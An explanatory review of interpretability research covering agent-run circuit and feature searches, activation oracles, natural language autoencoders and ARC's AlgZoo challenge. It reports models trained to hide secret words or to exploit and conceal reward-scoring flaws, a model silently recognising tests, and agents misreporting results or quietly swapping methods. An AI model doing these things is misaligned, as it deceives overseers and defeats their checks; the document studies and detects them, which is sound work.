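An agent can also do well because its language model was trained on the paper describing the circuit. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary and John circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. It gave the correct layer and number for the three main Name Mover Heads and the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but made a few mistakes about other heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

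Claude's memorization of the published answer would have been easy to miss. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly described the heads in its own words. Its explanations also contained errors, even though it could recite much of the published answer when asked. Memorization is not the only problem, because an agent can also guess a plausible mechanism from the prompt when a task is simple. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know the research but still guessed a procedure similar to the published one.

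To find out whether the agent used its experiments, the researchers mixed real results with randomly shuffled ones. If it relied only on memory, the noise should not have mattered. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so it was using the evidence. With less noise, accuracy barely changed, either because the real pattern was still visible or because Claude's memory filled the gaps. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

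Agents are less likely to have read about InterpBench's small circuits. The HyVE paper excludes two versions of the Mary and John task because agents may have read about them, and it notes that the Llama-3-8B circuit was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models tested. These safeguards weaken as new language models train on the papers that contain the answers.

### Swapping heads that should be interchangeable

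Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the network's behaviour. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies. The test swaps each set separately between two heads, measures how much the next-token predictions change on 40 prompts, and averages the two results to get a distance between the heads.

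An agent's explanations imply that certain heads belong together. If the grouping is good, distances should be small within a group and larger between groups. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

```
        distance to nearest other group - distance within own group
score = -----------------------------------------------------------
                        the larger of the two
```

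A head with an average distance of 0.2 to its own group and 0.5 to the nearest other group scores (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

On the five circuits tested, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but usually worse than the published ones. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more closely with the published research, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

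The test assesses only how an agent groups the heads. An agent that put all the Name Mover Heads together but described them as punctuation detectors would score as high as one that described them correctly. An agent that had memorized the groups would also pass. The method covers only attention heads, not MLP layers.

The distance can also be misleading. Two heads that hardly affect the output would look interchangeable even if they did different things. And swapping two heads that perform the same function in different layers might change the output, because each has learned to read the activations of its own layer. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent result from several runs of an agent.

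### Searching for features

Sometimes a researcher has no located circuit to start from and wants to find which part of a network represents a concept such as "Portuguese". *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten agents on 20 tasks of this kind. Each agent had to find the feature that best matched the concept among 131,072 that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent could write any text and see which features the text activated, or check how strongly particular features responded.

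The benchmark compares the chosen feature with one selected by experts, using three scores:

- **Rank** measures how prominent the feature is, compared with all the others, on texts that express the concept. The expert feature scores 100 by definition.
- **Selectivity** measures how reliably the feature responds more strongly to such texts than to others, including near misses such as an English text about Portuguese. If it does so in 96.5% of comparisons, the score is 93.
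- **Steering** measures whether adding the feature to the model's activations makes the model express the concept, for example by answering in Portuguese.

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choice | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest average) | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

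Tan and colleagues emphasise how far the agents lag behind the experts in steering, but the gap may partly reflect differences in how the features were chosen and tested. The agents could only observe activations during the search, so they could not try steering with a feature before submitting it. Some of the expert features came from public collections of features for steering. The benchmark also adjusted the steering strength for the agents' features to avoid garbled text, but kept it fixed for the experts' features.

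The search records show more clearly how agents go wrong. On the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then found that the phrase "Copycat killer" activated the feature even more, and correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat". On two other tasks, agents ran the right experiments but misread the results. Claude Opus 5 wrote suitable comparison texts for the Portuguese task but chose a feature that responded more strongly to English (4.50) than to Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that detected descriptions of symptoms. It chose one with an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that described no symptoms, and called this response negligible in its report.

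### Labels that compete with their own first draft

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents agents that find features and label them. For each proposed label, the labelling agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the label on seven measures and uses the weakest results to write a better one. One feature's first label was about knowledge and technology, but after testing it, the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

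Across many features, a refined label beat the original in 64% of cases with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the original label competed against as many as four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time by chance. The agents also revised their labels to improve the same measures that decided the winner. The French example shows that testing can correct a label, but the win rates don't show that it usually does. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final label, on measures the agent had not seen.

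### Mechanist and the belief heads

In the projects so far, people chose the circuit or the concept. In *Mechanist* (August 2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues describe a system that starts from a broad topic and proposes its own hypotheses. They gave it a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a library of 32 research methods. One agent proposes a hypothesis, a second runs the experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides what to revise.

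To measure Mechanist's reliability, its creators gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers, but not the papers or their code, and asked it to test them. Human experts scored its work at 83 to 92% on four aspects, from experimental design to analysis, about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code's. The creators ran this evaluation themselves, and it measures Mechanist's ability to test ideas rather than find them, because Mechanist was told each claim in advance.

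Its most relevant discovery for circuits concerns beliefs. Suppose a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. A model should answer "New Jersey" to a question about the final and "Los Angeles" to a question about what James believes. In the small language model Pythia-1B, Mechanist found one head that matters for the second kind of question and three that matter for the first:

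| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on the other person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 86% |
| The "attributed belief" head | 71% | 34% |
| The three "personal belief" heads | 21% | 100% |

Neither intervention did much damage to the model's general ability to predict text, and removing random heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the two kinds of answer depend on different heads.

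The evidence doesn't establish that the heads do what their names suggest. The first head might copy a place name that appears in the prompt, while the other three push the model towards what it learned in training. That would produce the same pattern without either group tracking who believes what. One could test this with prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone. As with the head in frac_prevs, removing a component can confirm that it matters without showing whether its description is correct.

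### Checking the research by running its code

An agent can produce research reports faster than people can check them, and a convincing report may not match the experiments behind it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, therefore built MechEvalAgent, which examines the plan, code, data and report together. It performs three kinds of check:

- **Coherence.** Does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions? This can reveal that an agent quietly replaced the planned method with one that gave better results.
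- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run, and does an independent repetition give the same results? The agent that repeats the work cannot see the original report, so it can't copy the expected numbers.
- **Generalizability.** Does the finding hold for new data or another model?

Mechanist has a related safeguard, in which a checking agent must trace each reported result to a completed experiment. This should catch reports of experiments that nobody ran, even if their wording raises no suspicion.

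Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects, 20 carried out by agents and ten written by people. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Many of the failures were mundane, such as missing packages or matrices of the wrong shape. Others affected the findings. In one project on how GPT-2 small completes acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the full model's, but all three repetitions gave about 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure from only some of the examples. In another project, the code meant to validate examples checked only whether they appeared in a list.

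MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they had not reported. Some of the 51 may be false alarms, because a project failed a check if it failed in any one of three runs. Each project also had only one human reviewer, and all the reviewers had co-written the paper. Simpler checkers that could not run code agreed with the human reviewers only about 45% of the time, compared with over 80% for the full system.

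However, rerunning the code cannot show that an experiment was the right one. The planned test of the head in frac_prevs could give the same result every time without showing whether the head attends equally to all tokens or favours the x's.

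## Models trained to describe another model's activations in words

A language model can be trained to take another model's activations as input and describe their content in words. This is quicker than using an agent, which may need a dozen experiments to describe one attention head. The trained model describes the whole residual stream at a single token of a single text, whereas a neuron label covers what one neuron responds to across many texts.

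### Asking questions about activations

Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 under the name LatentQA, but trained and tested their model on narrow kinds of questions. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used more varied training data and tested their models on problems unlike those in training.

An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target network. To ask about a film review, a researcher runs the target network on the review, saves the activations of, say, three tokens from one layer, and gives the oracle a prompt like this:

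```
Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?
```

The first three question marks are placeholders. Early in the oracle's own computation, a script adds one saved activation v to the oracle's activation h at each placeholder:

```
h' = h + |h| · v / |v|
```

The bars stand for a vector's length, so the added vector is always as long as h. If h is (0, 2) and v is (30, 40), which has length 50, the script adds 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This rescaling puts activations from different layers on the same scale. The oracle never receives the review itself.

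Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks:

- **Hidden instructions.** The target network has an instruction such as "act like a pirate", and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's tone or behaviour.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, for example whether a statement is true.
- **Missing text.** The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it receives. Any text can supply examples, so nobody has to write the answers.

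The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide information. In the Taboo test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles matched or beat every earlier method, including those that only prompt the model, on three of four such tests.

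The oracles often give wrong answers, and they rarely express uncertainty because they weren't trained to. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with oracles they trained themselves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. On a safety test about bypassing electronic locks, their oracle produced a false and unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was. An oracle can also base its answer on the question instead of the activation. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activation contains.

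### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore removed the question. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, each made from a copy of the target network. The verbalizer receives one activation and describes it in a few short passages. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of the descriptions, so no one has to know the right description in advance.

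The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

```
          average squared distance, rebuilt to real activation
FVE = 1 - ----------------------------------------------------
          average squared distance, mean to real activation
```

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation. The two-neuron network that computes the absolute value can serve as an example. If its inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, its mean activation is (2.5, 2.5). The input −10 gives (0, 10), whose squared distance from the mean is 2.5² + 7.5² = 62.5. For this one activation, three descriptions would score as follows:

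| Description | Best guess at the activation | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A number" | (2.5, 2.5) | 62.5 | 0 |
| "A negative number" | (0, 5) | 25 | 0.6 |
| "A number below −5" | (0, 7.5) | 6.25 | 0.9 |

A verbalizer that output only the sign of every input would also average 0.6 over all inputs. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, but they first scale every activation to the same length, a step the example omits.

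A high score does not require readable text, so the two parts could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and summarised what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training began. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of these summaries. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

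But the warm start also influences what the descriptions claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA whose warm start used implausible descriptions. After training, a judge model rated 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the original NLA. Both figures depend on how strict the judge was, but the gap suggests that reconstruction training does not correct a bad warm start.

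### Finding leads in an audit

Anthropic's researchers used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some.

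They also looked for signs that the model recognised a test when its output didn't mention one. For each transcript, they read descriptions at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, they flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

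In a separate exercise, auditing agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, but agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably. An NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help those that could search only the pretraining data, because a simple search quickly found documents about the flaws. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks the agents found.

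### A rhyme word and the steps around it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned "rabbit". This suggests that the model was representing a rhyme word.

That conclusion describes a state. An algorithm would state how the model arrived at the word and what it did with it, perhaps like this:

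1. Find words that rhyme with "grab it".
2. Keep one that fits a line about a carrot.
3. Store it at the line break.
4. Choose the words of the second line so that it can end with the stored word.

A model writing a rhyming couplet about a carrot could start with words that rhyme and keep one that fits the meaning, or start with animals that eat carrots and keep one that rhymes. Both algorithms would store "rabbit" at the line break, so a description of the model's activations there cannot show which one it uses, or whether it uses either.

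The researchers tested whether the model's internal state affects the ending. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's original activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although this worked only about half the time. The result supports a link between the stored word and the ending, but it doesn't show how the model found the word or shaped the line around it.

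Even a perfect description of the activations would leave out what the network does with them, as perfect neuron labels do. In the two-neuron network, "the input is −10" is enough to rebuild the activations (0, 10) exactly, so its FVE is 1 regardless of how the network uses those two numbers next.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs alone cannot currently reveal the algorithms a model implements. In one case from the audit of Opus 4.6, a second method supplied part of the mechanism. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance. An attribution graph then showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool call, outweighed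 a feature for the tool's 92.

### False details in true themes

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a judge model compare claims in the descriptions with the text the target network had read. They found false claims at "a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Broad claims were more reliable than specific ones. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage does not mention.

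Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers advise looking for repeated themes. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

Despite these errors, the descriptions depend closely on the activation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic on activations in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across some 30,000 combinations, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the expected word when the activations came from the words themselves. The descriptions almost never named the subtracted word. A verbalizer that merely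 wrote plausible text about the words in the sum would not treat subtracted words differently from added ones.

All these checks concern content that a reader can verify by looking it up, unlike claims that the model "planned" a rhyme or "suspected" a test.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this gap comes from the training objective. A description scores well if it gives the reconstructor enough information to pick out the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score.

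The same could happen in the two-neuron network. The description "A negative number, which the network will ignore" is false, but a reconstructor that uses only its first three words would still produce (0, 5) and score 0.6.

Some evidence fits this argument. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that its descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet simple classifiers were better at identifying the kind of activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a false but related claim did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that this would be expected if the score rewards closeness in meaning and not truth.

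The best reply is an experiment in which Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. It usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the difference to alter the model's activations. Odd answers became more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. So the words about reward corresponded to something that influenced the answer. Šekrst and Geld accept this but think the edit may have worked like a new instruction, in which case the result would not show that the original state was a belief about rewards. The experiment is also fragile, because the original behaviour does not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

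The argument shows that a high FVE is no evidence for the explanatory part of a description, but not that most descriptions are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree, and treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are hardest in the cases that matter most, such as a hidden aim that nobody planted. They also criticise the public presentation. The subtitle of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", is a stronger claim than the technical paper makes.

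A description may be correct about what an activation contains even when the network barely uses that information. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to particular names in the Mary and John task. With 15 of these features removed together, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly.

### Oracles that miss what they trained on

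An oracle can also leave out something that the activation does contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five secret words. They expected that an oracle trained on the activations of one such copy would become especially good at finding its word. Instead, it became worse. The results below are for copies that gave hints and had trained only on the word game:

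| The oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

(The 94% is far above the 21% in the first Taboo test, but that test used another model and other prompts.)

An oracle's blind spot is the word it was trained on. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from the oracle's internal activations, though it might only have been recognising which copy the activations came from. But when Bersia and Gaintseva undid the fine-tuning in some of the oracle's middle layers, the right word became more likely again, so the information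 had apparently reached the oracle but was lost before it answered.

The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but was never the answer to a question. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by training the oracle on the original model and then applying it to fine-tuned versions. But an auditor who retrains an oracle on a suspicious model, hoping to make it more accurate, could hide what they are looking for. The finding comes from one base model and five planted words, and the differences were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret.

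### What the transcript already reveals

A description of a model's activations could just repeat the input text. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people and then gave it only a person's name. LatentQA models did little better than chance at reading the facts from the fine-tuned model's activations. In a similar test, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles got about 14% right on open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they got 35% right. Descriptions can therefore include some knowledge that comes from the model and not the text, though the oracles missed most of it.

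Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written English essays, the period of old books and the age of bloggers. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The clues were therefore in the text, and an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions to find them. But the stronger model's answer would not show what Qwen had noticed, which is often what an auditor wants to know.

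Descriptions have been less useful for predicting behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods that use activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's answer. An extracted algorithm should make this prediction possible because one can run it on the changed prompt, while a description of the model's state on the original prompt may not contain the answer.

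Describing activations in words has had mixed results as a way to compare a fine-tuned model with its original. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the secret word from most Taboo models by describing the difference between the two models' activations. On models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, their method did better than one that uses only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing methods.

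### More layers and fewer false claims

Mossing also worked on the original NLAs, and some of the changes he and Bazzani made address known weaknesses in the originals. Their verbalizer takes in activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. In a short final phase of training, a judge model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. The new version did better on most of Mossing and Bazzani's tests.

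The reward for true claims made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) addresses false details differently, by having a model first write out what an activation contains without seeing any question about it.

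The compute required is a further obstacle, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This helped detect invented facts, which leave traces across a whole passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because the descriptions mention those words mostly at the start of the assistant's reply.

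Longer training does not reliably help either. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The reward for true claims cannot easily correct this, because the judge checks claims against the text, and the text does not show which method the model used.

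## A 432-parameter network not yet fully explained

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of very small networks for testing how completely anyone can explain a network. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment. The networks are recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights and biases), trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into explaining a network with 432 parameters, but had not succeeded.

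MIPS, the method used by Michaud and colleagues, extracted correct programs from small recurrent networks for 32 of 62 tasks, but it worked with integers and bits, and only with networks that made no mistakes on a test batch. The 432-parameter network works with real numbers and gets about one list in 21 wrong, and ARC wants any explanation to account for these mistakes too.

### Predicting accuracy from the weights

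For ARC, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs from its structure, without running it on examples. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. The two-neuron network that computes the absolute value can serve as an example, if we estimate its average output instead of its accuracy for inputs that follow a standard bell curve. One could run the network on 10,000 random inputs and average the results. A mechanistic estimate instead uses the fact that each neuron passes on one half of the curve. Each half contributes 0.399, so the average output is 0.798.

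Mechanistic estimates can be crude. If a network must choose among ten positions, 10% accuracy is a mechanistic estimate that someone could make without looking at the weights. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

The first score compares a method's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on a small network. The 432-parameter network needs about 2,900 multiplications per list, so running it on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million, which a laptop can do easily. That typically gives the network's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always match or beat sampling with the same amount of computation, provided it gets suitable hints about the network.

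The second score is surprise accounting, which the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines as

```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains
```

Both parts are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

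| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four | 1 | about 106 | about 107 |
| The OR joins two halves, and one is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation takes 23 bits because 23 separate details of the gates have to match. It leaves nothing unexplained, since a statement or its negation is always true.

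ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select it. For example, training equivalent to picking the best of 2⁴⁰ random networks counts as 40 bits. By this standard, a lookup table can be a good enough explanation of memorized facts, as long as no shorter explanation exists.

An estimate is weaker than the proofs Tegmark wants. ARC thinks proofs about large networks are unworkable, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts. A mechanistic estimate assumes that parts are unrelated until someone finds a relation, just as a mathematician would guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. A relation found later may overturn the estimate.

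### The network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, x0 and x1, and has to say which position holds the second-largest, which here means the smaller. Rescaling the neurons, which leaves the outputs unchanged, gives this form:

```
after x0:   u = ReLU(x0)                   v = ReLU(-x0)
after x1:   U = ReLU(x1 - p·u + q·v)       V = ReLU(-x1 + r·u - s·v)
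D = B·V - A·U
```

D is the score for the second position minus the score for the first, so it should be positive when x1 is smaller and negative when x0 is smaller. In the trained network, p and s are between 0 and 1, q and r are at least 1, and A and B are positive.

Each ReLU is either on or off, so D is a simple linear formula within each region of inputs. When x0 is positive, there are three regions:

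| Region | Neurons on | D |
|---|---|---|
| x1 below p·x0 | V | B·r·x0 − B·x1 |
| x1 between p·x0 and r·x0 | U and V | (A·p + B·r)·x0 − (A + B)·x1 |
| x1 above r·x0 | U | A·p·x0 − A·x1 |

The network is always right in the first region, where x1 is smaller than x0 and D is positive, and in the third. Mistakes can occur only in the middle region, where the two numbers are close together. If the coefficients A·p + B·r and A + B were equal, D would change sign exactly where x1 = x0. In the trained network, the coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network gives the wrong answer when x1 and x0 differ by less than about 0.05%. Negative values of x0 give three more regions with the same pattern.

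The error rate follows from geometry. ARC draws both inputs from a standard bell curve, so every direction in the plane of x0 and x1 is equally likely. The wrong answers fill two thin wedges, one for positive and one for negative x0. Each has an angle of about ½ · 1/2,048 radians, and a full turn is 2π radians, so:

```
error rate = (1/2,048) / 2π = about 1 in 13,000
```

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took only a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to get as close.

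ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each because 2,048 is 2¹¹

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining. The four comparisons in the second item seem redundant, because they follow from the sizes of p, q, r and s, so 36 bits might be enough. The count depends somewhat on how someone writes up the explanation. The estimate of the optimization is even less exact. ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly matches" it, because training probably had to push the middle coefficients close together.

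The analysis also shows how to repair the network. Setting p, q, r and s to 1, and A equal to B, makes D proportional to x0 − x1, which always has the right sign.

Checking regions one by one is feasible when there are six, but their number grows exponentially with depth. The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, although it could build by hand an improved version that is 99.99% accurate.

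### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons, and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable job. Four of them approximately follow these rules, where x is the latest input and the neurons on the right have their values from the previous step:

```
neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
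neuron 4 = ReLU(x - neuron 2 - neuron 4)
neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 - x)
neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 - x)
```

With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, they take these values:

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. After the last input, neuron 7 plus that input is 5 + 4 = 9, the largest number in the list. Neuron 6 plus that input is 2 + 4 = 6, the largest number when the 9 is left out. Leaving out the 9 changes the maximum, so 9 must be the largest number and 6 the second-largest. Neuron 1 works like neuron 6 but leaves out the input one step further back.

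ARC extended this idea to design a 22-neuron network that computes all ten of these maxima with one input left out and is 99% accurate. In the trained network, however, most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its design. The rules above are also approximate, and their errors grow for the more complicated neurons. ARC therefore had a partial description of the algorithm but no good estimate of how often the trained network fails.

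ARC's test is stricter than the standard for neuron labels, by which five exact-looking formulas would be an excellent result. In ARC's test, the unexplained neurons and the approximation errors all affect the accuracy. ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on this network. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies.

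### Attempts to meet the challenge

Two readers took up the challenge in replies to the Alignment Research Center's forum version. One found that four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the neurons' activations, though only about 95% on some subsets. The reader called this "far from a complete explanation", because they had not yet examined ten other neurons or worked out how the network tracks positions.

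The other reader, Martin Keane, found that the network seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. When someone asked for an accuracy estimate based on this account, Keane reported getting close and described a way to reduce the network to linear steps once one knows which ReLUs are on. Neither reader gave an estimate in the thread.

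ARC still considered the challenge open in August 2026. Paul Christiano had just returned as its executive director, and in the discussion under his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us". He added that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks". That is more pessimistic than the January account of the ten-parameter network, perhaps because he meant methods that would scale to large networks.

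A commenter in the same discussion claimed to have solved the 432-parameter network, and posted a summary written by the language model Fable. According to the summary, calculating the network's accuracy from its weights and estimating it by sampling both give 0.953019. Outsiders cannot check this because the code is in a private repository. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because an independent sample would need roughly a hundred billion lists to determine the accuracy to six decimal places. Both figures may therefore come from the same sampled lists, in which case the calculation would sort known mistakes into categories without predicting how many there are. The summary also doesn't compare how much compute the calculation and sampling need, which the challenge requires.

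### Starting again from random networks

ARC itself has turned to untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the averages and correlations of the activations from layer to layer, correcting for departures from a bell curve. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of their method had about 10 to 100 times less error than sampling did with the same amount of computation. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

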